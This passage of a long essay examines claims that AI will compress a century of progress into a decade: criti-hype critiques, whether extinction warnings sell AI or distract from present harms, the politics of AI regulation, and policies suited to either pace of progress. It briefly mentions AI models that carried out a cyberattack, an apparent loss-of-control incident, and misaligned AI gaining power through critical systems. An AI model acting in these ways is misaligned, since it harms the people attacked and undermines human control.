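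Amodei's broadest commitment is that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely. He still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Mowshowitz complains that Amodei explains neither why he thinks safe development is possible nor how he would find out that it wasn't. He wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every country and company joined it. The answer would distinguish Amodei's fear of losing to China from his confidence in the technology. Until Anthropic says what evidence would make it stop, outsiders can't tell whether it is keeping its promise.

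## Does repeating the claim help the companies?

Some critics think that talk of AI powerful enough to transform or end the world helps to sell AI, even when the speaker opposes the companies. To them, it hardly matters whether Amodei means what he writes. If these critics are right, risk writers who repeat the acceleration claim are giving the industry free publicity.

### Criti-hype

Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" in a 2021 essay, *You're Doing It Wrong*, for criticism that accepts and spreads the claims of a technology's promoters. The critic agrees that the technology will bring extraordinary change but predicts dangers instead of benefits. One of Vinsel's examples was *The Social Dilemma*, a 2020 documentary in which former employees of social media companies warn that the companies can steer what people think and do. The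 companies want advertisers to believe roughly the same thing, and Vinsel doubted that it was true.

Critics can do this without being dishonest. When hardly anyone uses a technology yet, it has few effects to study, so critics have to rely on its developers' predictions. Alarming predictions also attract readers and research grants. In a 2024 follow-up, which NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is* summarises, Vinsel complains that academics who denounce the harms of technology often study the latest hyped inventions instead of anything hurting people now. He discussed AI doom in the same terms on a podcast, Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*.

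Some writing on the acceleration claim fits Vinsel's description. When Forethought borrows "country of geniuses" from Amodei to warn about bioweapons, it keeps the idea of a compressed century but changes what happens in it. But MacAskill and Moorhouse also tried to calculate the speed-up themselves, and Good and Vinge had the basic idea before any of today's AI companies existed. Vinsel's criticism is strongest against writers who repeat a company's forecast without checking it.

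### Bender and Hanna's version

The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna are harsher in *The AI Con* (2025). The book opens with a US Senate forum in late 2023, where Senator Chuck Schumer asked everyone for their "p(doom)", the probability that AI destroys humanity. The answers ranged from 0 to 90 percent. Bender and Hanna think such numbers come from fantasy. They call the language of p(doom) "a ruse" that keeps people's attention on imaginary disasters and makes the builders of AI look almost godlike.

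In the KQED interview *Beyond the AI Hype Machine*, Bender says that "doomers" and "boosters" both think AI is real, imminent and inevitable, and disagree only about whether it will kill everyone or solve every problem. She also objects to "citations to the future", in which people excuse a technology's faults because of what it will do later. Nobody defends a car that gets 35 miles to the gallon by saying that a later model will get 50. The acceleration claim is a very large-scale example of such a citation.

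Bender and Hanna's criticism depends on AI being much weaker than its promoters say. They describe language models as systems that string likely words together. A hostile review, *"The AI Con" Con*, objects that this description leaves out the abilities models gain from later training by trial and error. Their book also went to press in late 2024, as Eye magazine points out, before the Hugging Face incident. That incident doesn't make extinction likely, but it is now harder to dismiss every story about losing control of AI as one of the "fake scenarios" mentioned in net.wars' sympathetic review, *The AI Con* (2025).

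Bender and Hanna accept that some people who sell AI seem to believe their own marketing. So the dispute is mainly about what the warnings do, whatever the motive, and critics claim four different effects:

| Alleged effect | What would be evidence for it |
|---|---|
| Warnings advertise how powerful AI is | Customers or investors pay more after hearing them |
| Warnings bring money and talent to AGI | Founders, staff or funders got involved because of the danger |
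| Warnings distract people from present harms | Concern, money or lawmaking moves away from those harms |
| Warnings produce rules that protect large firms | Large firms want the rules, and small rivals suffer from them |

### Do warnings sell AI?

Kherroubi Garcia (2026), in *Tech Futures*, compares the warnings to a sales technique called FUD ("fear, uncertainty, and doubt"). Gene Amdahl coined the term in the 1970s for the way IBM's salespeople scared customers away from his company's computers. Kherroubi Garcia thinks AI companies have adapted the technique by spreading fear about their own products. His examples include OpenAI, which announced in 2019 that it wouldn't release its full GPT-2 model because people might misuse it, and Anthropic, which withheld Mythos from the general public in April 2026.

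The comparison with IBM is weak in one respect, because IBM's customers feared the alternative and so had a reason to stay, but someone who fears Anthropic's model has no such reason to buy it. Kherroubi Garcia answers that the companies are selling trust. If a technology is dangerous and hard to understand, the public may decide that only its inventors can manage it.

GPT-2 is his better example. OpenAI released the full model nine months after its warning, having found no strong evidence of misuse, so the warning had brought a lot of publicity for a danger that hadn't appeared. Mythos is a weaker example because Anthropic warned that such a model could be used for serious cyberattacks, and a competitor's models carried one out three months later.

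If warnings helped sell AI, we would expect them from the heads of the companies with the most AI to sell. By late 2024, nine of the world's ten most valuable companies were technology firms, and Elon Musk was the only one of their current heads who said explicitly that AI threatened human existence. Satya Nadella of Microsoft said he was "not at all worried" about AGI. Jensen Huang of Nvidia compared AI to a microwave oven, and Nvidia's value still rose from $421 billion to $3.4 trillion in the two years after ChatGPT came out. The journalist Cade Metz reports that Mark Zuckerberg tried in 2014 to persuade Musk to tone down his warnings, because Zuckerberg didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would do harm.

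OpenAI and Anthropic may be different, since they had no phone or advertising business and depended on what people thought AI would become. Altman wrote in February 2015 that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. By November 2023, when OpenAI had regulators and millions of customers to deal with, he thought "we're heading towards the best world ever". A cynic could say he used fear to attract support and dropped it once it became a liability, but he may also have changed his mind. Either way, his record suggests warnings are more useful to a young AI company than to an established one.

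### Did fear of AI build the AI companies?

There is much better evidence that worry about AI brought people and money into building it. In May 2015, Altman emailed Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop people from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. They launched OpenAI that December. DeepMind's founders met Peter Thiel, one of their first investors, through a conference that Yudkowsky's institute had helped organise.

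Amodei and six other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and their stated reason was safety. Salon (2024) reports that Tallinn put in $25 million and led a first large funding round of $124 million. The magazine asks why someone who thinks the race to AGI could kill everyone would fund one of the companies in it. It quotes Noam Chomsky's remark that the easy way to reduce terror is to "stop participating in it". Bender and Hanna make a similar complaint in a passage quoted in Eye magazine. They would expect people who worry about humanity's future to work on cutting carbon emissions, but instead they see "a mad dash towards ever-larger models" that use more and more energy.

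Tallinn could answer with Amodei's "Race to the Top", in which careless companies copy a careful one. But Amodei admits that this speeds up the whole field. So this charge could be right even if the founders were completely sincere.

It is less clear how much difference the early money made. Bender and Hanna themselves describe a secret auction in December 2012, at which Google, Microsoft, Baidu and DeepMind bid for the company of the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton and two of his students. The company had no product, only a paper on a successful method, and Google paid $44 million for it. Attendance at the field's main conference grew from 1,354 in 2010 to 13,000 in 2019. Most of these people and companies were interested in a technique that worked, and few had come because of the risk of extinction. By March 2024, Amazon alone had invested $4 billion in Anthropic, about 32 times the round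 that Tallinn led.

Fear of AI therefore helped decide which companies would lead, and may have brought their progress forward by some years, although large technology firms would probably have pursued advanced AI anyway. Besides the acceleration claim, the early funders believed that somebody was bound to build AGI and that it had better be someone careful. A writer who accepts the acceleration claim but wants everyone to stop doesn't give investors that reason to fund a company, though some people, as Karnofsky feared, will remember only that the technology is powerful.

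### Do extinction warnings distract from present harms?

Bender and Hanna want people to discuss harms that have already happened. In January 2020, for example, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his young daughters because software wrongly matched his driver's licence to a picture of a thief. Three years later they held Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for eleven hours after a similar mistake. Teenagers use image generators to make fake nude pictures of their classmates.

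Before ChatGPT became famous, experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, a 2022 study, already feared that vivid stories about superintelligence would draw attention from more pressing problems. In a June 2023 editorial, *Nature* urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday. By then, the subject had reached the White House and 10 Downing Street, according to *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the editorial.

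Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the idea in three online experiments with 10,800 people, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. Each participant saw five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, five about harms such as bias and misinformation, five about benefits, or, in the control group, none. Everyone then rated how likely AI was to cause various outcomes and how serious those would be.

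The extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They didn't make people less worried about immediate harms, which every group thought more likely than extinction. In the first experiment, ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harms rose by 0.18 points. There was one hint of distraction in the second experiment, where people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That result narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests. In the larger third experiment, the rating rose by 0.11 points, which could easily be chance.

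This is good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make people care less about bias. It is weaker evidence about distraction in public life, because nobody in the experiments had to choose between topics. A newspaper that prints a story about extinction has less room for one about wrongful arrests, and a senator who spends a morning on p(doom) has less time for other issues. The rise in perceived capability also gives a little support to the charge that the claim works as advertising, though people who believe AI might kill them may not want to buy it.

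A writer on the Effective Altruism Forum who works in AI governance looked for effects outside the laboratory. In late 2023, after a spring of open letters about extinction, this writer compared five kinds of evidence:

- **Policy.** President Biden's executive order on AI that October covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to fight biased AI, called it "quite comprehensive". But at Britain's AI Safety Summit the next month, three of the four roundtables on risks were about dangers related to extinction.
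- **Searches.** Google searches for algorithmic bias and AI ethics went up. A statistical model suggested that interest in extinction might have reduced interest in copyright, but it had little clear effect on most other topics.
- **Followers.** Bender and other critics of present harms gained followers on Twitter at least as fast as before.
- **Grants.** In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years. In August 2023 it gave $1.33 million over three years, raising the yearly amount from about $114,000 to $443,000.
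- **Climate change.** The writer wondered whether concern about the climate had distracted people from air pollution, and found no clear answer.

The writer admits that each kind of evidence is weak. Grants take months to arrange, so some of the decisions may have come before the letters. ChatGPT also made every AI topic more popular, which could have hidden a real distraction. The writer is also closer to people who worry about extinction than to their critics. Still, if the distraction had been severe, some of these measures should have fallen, and almost none did.

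Bender and Hanna still make this charge. In their May 2026 podcast episode *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole*, they criticised Senator Bernie Sanders for hosting a panel on AI as an existential threat. But Sanders had called a few months earlier for a halt to building new data centres, partly because of what AI could do to workers, so his fear of extinction doesn't seem to have made him forget about jobs.

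### Who wants regulation?

Rules can protect large companies because obeying them often costs about the same whatever a company's size. A licence that costs $10 million a year would take 0.05 percent of the revenue of a company that earns $20 billion, but half the revenue of a start-up that earns $20 million. So critics had good reason to be suspicious when Altman told the US Senate in May 2023 that a new agency should license the most capable AI models.

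But the companies mostly fought the binding rules that lawmakers later proposed. In 2024 a California bill, SB 1047, would have required safety plans from developers who spent more than $100 million to train a model. That threshold spared small firms, so the bill would have done little to protect large ones from competition. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it. Anthropic said the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The governor vetoed the bill.

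The companies split more openly in 2025. In March, OpenAI asked the federal government to override state laws on AI. Congress then considered stopping states from regulating AI for ten years, which Amodei publicly opposed, and the Senate rejected the idea by 99 votes to 1. In September, California passed a milder law, SB 53, which makes the largest developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Anthropic endorsed it, while OpenAI wanted to let companies comply by following federal or European arrangements instead. The strictest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, so a cost of $10 million would be less than 2 percent of their revenue.

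Both sides also paid for election campaigns. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz helped start a political fund with more than $100 million. It campaigned against Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's law on AI safety. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who favour regulation.

Anthropic's record fits the charge better than OpenAI's does. It has supported rules it could easily afford to follow, and the limits it wants on chip sales to China would hold back foreign competitors. But SB 53 burdens Anthropic more than it burdens any start-up. The law Amodei asked for in November 2026 would also let regulators block Anthropic's own products, which would be a strange request if his only aim were to protect them.

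Kherroubi Garcia makes a different accusation, that fear persuades regulators to stay away and leave safety to the experts. The voluntary White House accord of September 2026 is some evidence for this, because it let the companies police themselves. But critics need to say in advance what an honest company would do, because they can't count both support for regulation and opposition to it as equally good signs of bad faith.

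### Does it matter who benefits?

A claim can be true even if someone profits from it. Companies that build flood defences profit from forecasts of floods, but those forecasts can still be accurate. If AI will compress a century of progress into a decade, people need to know that, however much it helps Anthropic raise money.

Many of the people giving warnings also have nothing to gain. Yoshua Bengio, one of the researchers who developed modern AI, turned down the big technology companies and became one of the best-known people to warn about extinction. *AI 2027*'s lead author, Kokotajlo, left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although he expected the refusal to cost him most of his family's wealth. In the KQED interview, Hanna wrongly says that he works at OpenAI, as evidence that doomers and boosters are often the same people.

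Others want measures that would ruin the companies' plans. Yudkowsky and Soares want a worldwide ban on building superintelligence, so Bender is wrong to say that doomers in general think it inevitable. Kherroubi Garcia lists the Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023 among his examples of FUD, but the institute is a nonprofit that sells no AI, and its letter asked every AI company to stop training its most powerful systems for at least six months. Musk's signature complicates this example, because he set up his own AI company in the month he signed. TheWrap's *AI Doomers Are Finally Getting Some Long Overdue Blowback* says that others can still exploit people who reached their conclusions in good faith.

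These replies work well for arguments that anyone can check. Readers can judge whether MacAskill and Moorhouse's equation is a good model of research without knowing who paid for it. The replies work less well when the evidence comes from the companies. A reader who sees Anthropic's figure for how much research its models lead has to decide how far to trust Anthropic.

A company's announcement that AI has sharply accelerated its research is weak evidence if the company would probably say so even if it weren't true. Suppose, using invented numbers, that you think there is a 30 percent chance the claim is true. If the company would make it 90 percent of the time when it was true and 60 percent of the time when it wasn't, the announcement should raise your estimate only to 39 percent. The same announcement from an independent tester who would make it 90 percent of the time when it was true but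 only 10 percent of the time when it wasn't should raise your estimate to 79 percent.

A company can publish figures that favor it without lying, because it can choose which of several honest measurements to publish and its staff may be more optimistic than most people. METR's November estimate therefore deserves more weight than Anthropic's own figures, even though Anthropic supplied the data.

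## What does an argument gain or lose by accepting its opponents' claim?

A writer who distrusts Anthropic's figures can still use the acceleration claim, because using a claim doesn't always mean vouching for it. Writers can use this one in three ways. They can assert that AI will compress a century of progress into a decade and base a warning on that. They can grant the claim for the sake of argument and tell someone who already believes it what else would follow. Or they can plan for compression as one possibility and ask what people should do while nobody knows whether it will happen.

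A writer who asserts the claim needs good evidence that it is true, while one who grants it needs only a listener who believes it and a sound inference from it. Planning for it makes sense only if it is likely enough to justify preparing.

### Arguing from what the other side believes

Granting an opponent's premise is an old technique that logicians call arguing *ex concessis*, from the Latin word for a concession. A French dictionary entry, *Ex concessis* (2021), defines it as drawing conclusions from beliefs that the audience already accepts, whether or not the person arguing shares them.

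Arguing from an opponent's claim has an older name, *argumentum ad hominem*, which now usually means a personal attack. According to *Is there an argumentum ad hominem fallacy?*, Galileo used the phrase for arguments from premises that the opponent accepted but the arguer did not. Isaac Watts, who wrote on logic, applied it to any argument built on the other side's professed opinions, "whether the opinions be true or false".

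When an argument starts from its opponent's claim, the opponent has to accept the conclusion, take back the claim, or show that the conclusion doesn't follow. If a critic told the heads of AI companies that AI able to do a century of biology in a decade could also do a century of work on biological weapons, Dario Amodei of Anthropic would largely accept this. Another executive could reply that AI won't speed up biology that much, but would then have to give up the promise of rapid cures. A third could say that defences will improve faster than weapons, which is a real objection that people can investigate.

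An argument that accepts its opponents' claim has a serious limit, because it gives no reason to worry to anyone who doesn't believe that claim. Aristotle distinguished an absolute proof from a proof relative to a particular person. In 1826 the logician Richard Whately wrote that arguing from someone's concessions becomes a fallacy when the arguer claims to have proved the conclusion absolutely. For example, the executives who expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over three years can agree that a century of progress in a decade would be dangerous and still not worry, because they never accepted that it will happen.

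### How writers use the claim

In one section of *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse move from exploring what would follow if the claim were true to asserting it. They first ask readers to imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening in ten years. They then imagine the next hundred years of discoveries compressed in the same way, and say that this is "*not* just a thought experiment: it is in fact likely".

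They make the switch openly and then defend it with their calculation of research effort. But readers who have just pictured the Cuban Missile Crisis lasting 31 hours may find compression easier to believe before they see any evidence for it.

Near the end of the paper, MacAskill and Moorhouse say they think an intelligence explosion this century is more likely than not, but they can't be sure. They compare preparing for one to buying home insurance before there is any smoke. Someone who thinks an explosion is unlikely could accept the advice to prepare and still reject the earlier assertion.

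Karnofsky was also planning when he ended his series by urging readers to do things that would help on any view.

Sceptics can grant the claim too. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), the sceptics Narayanan and Kapoor agree with three of the people behind *AI 2027* that if companies developed and deployed "strong AGI" within the next decade, "things would not be normal at all". The paper defines strong AGI as AI that can do virtually everything people can, just as well but faster and cheaper. Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect it soon, because they think developers could build it only through long experience with the real world.

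### When most of the risk disappears from view

A writer who asserts the claim can make their case look weaker than it is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a risk writer gives compression a 30 percent chance and puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20 percent with compression and 5 percent without it. The total risk is then 9.5 percent, of which 6 points come from futures with compression (0.30 × 20) and 3.5 points from futures without it (0.70 × 5).

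Now suppose a sceptic agrees with the writer about everything except the chance of compression, which the sceptic puts at 2 percent:

| | Risk through compression | Risk without compression | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk writer | 6% | 3.5% | 9.5% |
| Sceptic | 0.4% | 4.9% | 5.3% |
| Sceptic who also thinks AI is safer at normal speed | 0.4% | 1% | 1.4% |

If the writer discusses only compression, the sceptic will hear a case for a risk of 0.4 percent and may stop listening. But by the sceptic's own numbers, the total risk is 5.3 percent, more than half of the writer's total. The writer has therefore left out more than nine-tenths of the risk that should worry this reader.

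The example works only if the sceptic accepts the figure of 5 percent for a world without compression, and many sceptics wouldn't. People often doubt compression because they doubt that AI will become very capable, and this doubt would also lower their estimate of the risk without compression. The last row of the table shows someone who puts that risk at 1 percent. That person's total risk is much lower, but most of it still comes from futures in which science doesn't speed up.

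For some dangers, though, a sceptic is right to think that little of the argument is left without compression. A machine that builds weapons atom by atom, for example, would probably stay decades away without faster science, so a writer who warns about it for the next decade has to argue for compression.

### What does asserting the claim cost?

A writer who takes the claim from AI companies also takes on any mistakes in it. If Amodei is wrong about how quickly drug trials can go, a risk writer who relies on his compressed century is wrong too. Readers may not notice, because a promoter and a critic who agree seem to have reached the claim independently, even when one got it from the other. *The AI doomers are not making an argument. They’re selling a worldview* describes a similar problem with whole outlooks on AI. When assumptions, evidence and values fit together into one story, outsiders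 struggle to spot a faulty part, and the story can seem more plausible than it is.

A writer who asserts the claim must also count the benefits of faster progress and the lives lost if those benefits come late. A writer who only grants the claim for the sake of argument must count them too, because the supposed progress would produce cures as well as weapons.

MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that a century of technological progress would more than double average incomes, though perhaps not within the decade, and that robots and AI workers could raise them much further. They also think some of the gains would reduce the danger by making societies more willing to pay for safety and giving rival countries more reason to cooperate. Acknowledging these benefits can therefore help a writer argue for careful preparation, but it makes it harder to argue for stopping AI development.

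A third disadvantage is that an argument loses credibility when a dated forecast fails. When *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, the median date for strong AGI was 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for both Lifland and their co-author Thomas Larsen. By November, according to Kapoor and colleagues, the medians were 2030 for Kokotajlo, 2035 for Lifland and 2033 for Larsen. Forecasters should change their estimates when the evidence changes. But the scenario has a year in its title, and if 2027 passes without superintelligence, many people will remember that the warning was wrong. Some will then also dismiss its points about misalignment, even though those don't depend on the year.

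Cautious forecasts can also be wrong. The same five people expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. OpenAI's 722 mathematical manuscripts of October 2026 already make that forecast look doubtful, if mathematics counts as science and the results hold up.

### What does it gain?

People who promote AI can't easily dismiss a warning that starts from their own prediction. A company that tells investors its models will soon outperform all human biologists can't also tell lawmakers that the models are too weak to be dangerous. It can still argue that the danger is manageable, but it has to explain how.

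A writer can get this benefit by granting the claim without asserting it. Asserting it may even weaken the warning, because the discussion can shift to whether AI will speed up science, and the company no longer has to defend its own prediction.

MacAskill and Moorhouse claim another benefit, that preparing early wastes little if the explosion never comes. One of their examples is the "if-then commitment", a promise to take certain precautions if a test shows that AI has some dangerous ability. Until then, a company pays only for designing and running the tests.

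This is a good argument for planning, and nobody has to assert the claim to make it, just as people insure their homes without expecting them to burn down. But it justifies only cheap precautions, not a crash programme to build AGI before China does.

### Where do optimists and pessimists part ways?

Granting a claim is most useful when it settles a dispute that would otherwise block the discussion. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) looked for the points where people with opposite views about AI contradict each other. They used almost all of the first 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, which consists of long interviews, many with AI researchers and company leaders.

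Language models did most of the analysis. At each stage, two models worked separately, and a third compared their results and made the final decision. The models broke each guest's argument into five kinds of premise: present or past facts, forecasts, claims about causes, definitions and value judgements. They also added unstated premises that an argument needed to make sense.

The interviews contained 87 optimistic conclusions about existential risk and 106 pessimistic ones. Koçak and colleagues paired each optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one from a different speaker, and the models classified 7,526 of the 9,182 pairs as contradictory. The researchers then used the models to look for "root" disagreements, those that would remain even if the speakers settled their other differences.

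The optimists and pessimists disagreed mostly about how AI would develop and what it would do, and much less about what had already happened or what outcomes would be good. On average, claims about causes made up about 40 percent of the root disagreements in a pair, forecasts about 26 percent, and value judgements 11 percent. Facts made up only 19 percent, although they were 39 percent of the premises.

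One pair shows how much can depend on the speed of AI progress. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, thinks people can manage the risks. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, thinks nobody can control superintelligence permanently. The models found three root disagreements between them and four that followed from one of the three, which was whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up. The other two root disagreements were whether good AI systems could defeat rogue ones, and whether people's record of finding countermeasures to new technologies is any guide when the first failure could be final.

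If Yampolskiy granted that AI will improve gradually, the two would therefore have much less to argue about, but they would still disagree. The study also catalogued each side's arguments. Of the 115 pessimistic ones, 35 were about how quickly AI could become powerful enough to be decisive, 35 were about whether people can control AI's goals and behaviour, and 45 were about other matters, such as misuse by governments. So about 70 percent were mainly about something other than speed. Even the 35 about speed mostly concerned AI itself, and few of them would need a century of progress in medicine or physics.

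These results come from the guests of one podcast, who are not typical of the public or even of AI researchers. Two doctoral students checked 200 of the extracted arguments and accepted 196 without reservation. But they worked from summaries that language models had written, and they did not check the later comparisons between speakers. The models may also have missed values that speakers did not state. However, Koçak and colleagues cite an earlier project in which experts with opposing views debated directly for months. Those experts also differed mainly over causes and forecasts, and their views hardly converged.

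### Policies for either speed

People who disagree about a forecast may still agree on what to do. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, from Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, explains why a middle ground between their view and *AI 2027* is hard to find. But when people from both camps spent two days at a workshop in July 2025 looking for strong disagreements about the next few years, they found none.

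In the essay that followed, they agreed on several policies. The table compares three of these with two that MacAskill and Moorhouse discuss:

| Policy | If science keeps roughly its present speed | If a century of progress takes a decade |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits and protection for whistleblowers | Exposes faults and broken promises | Also warns of a secret intelligence explosion |
| No AI control of nuclear weapons or other critical systems | Prevents accidents by unreliable AI | Also denies misaligned AI an easy route to power |
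| Government staff who understand AI | Better laws and public services | Officials have some chance of keeping up |
| Early limits on claiming resources in space | Could wait for decades | May be needed before one country takes most of them |
| A US-China promise to share power after superintelligence | Little reason to sign | Possible only before anyone knows who will win |

The audits, the restrictions on critical systems and the government expertise make sense at either speed, but the limits on resources in space and the promise to share power make sense now only to someone who takes compression seriously. The two camps sometimes support the same policy for different reasons. Narayanan and Kapoor think restrictions on what AI can do will help keep it under control. *AI 2027* expects such restrictions to fail once AI is far more capable than people, so it treats them as a way to gain time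 while researchers solve alignment.

They also disagree about how much to spend on distant dangers. On the *AI 2027* side, AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects the idea that people shouldn't prepare for risks that are "insufficiently immediate". The invented numbers from earlier show why a sceptic might spend less. Suppose a policy works only under compression, where it cuts the risk by a tenth, from 20 to 18 percent. It lowers the risk writer's estimate of the total risk by 0.6 percentage points and the sceptic's by only 0.04, so the sceptic should be willing to pay a fifteenth as much for it. A policy that cut the risk without compression by a tenth, from 5 to 4.5 percent, would lower the writer's estimate by 0.35 points and the sceptic's by 0.49, so the sceptic has more reason than the writer to support it.

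A policy that makes sense only if progress is compressed can become more acceptable to sceptics if it takes effect only when compression begins. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest limits on resources in space that would start once an intelligence explosion is under way, or once the space economy reaches 1 percent the size of Earth's. A sceptic who thinks neither will happen could sign such an agreement and expect to lose little.

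Governments would need to agree in advance on what counts as the start of an intelligence explosion. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives the example of AI automating half the work of machine learning researchers. A company close to that threshold would have a reason to underreport how much work it had automated, so outside evaluators would have to measure it, with enough access to check the company's records.
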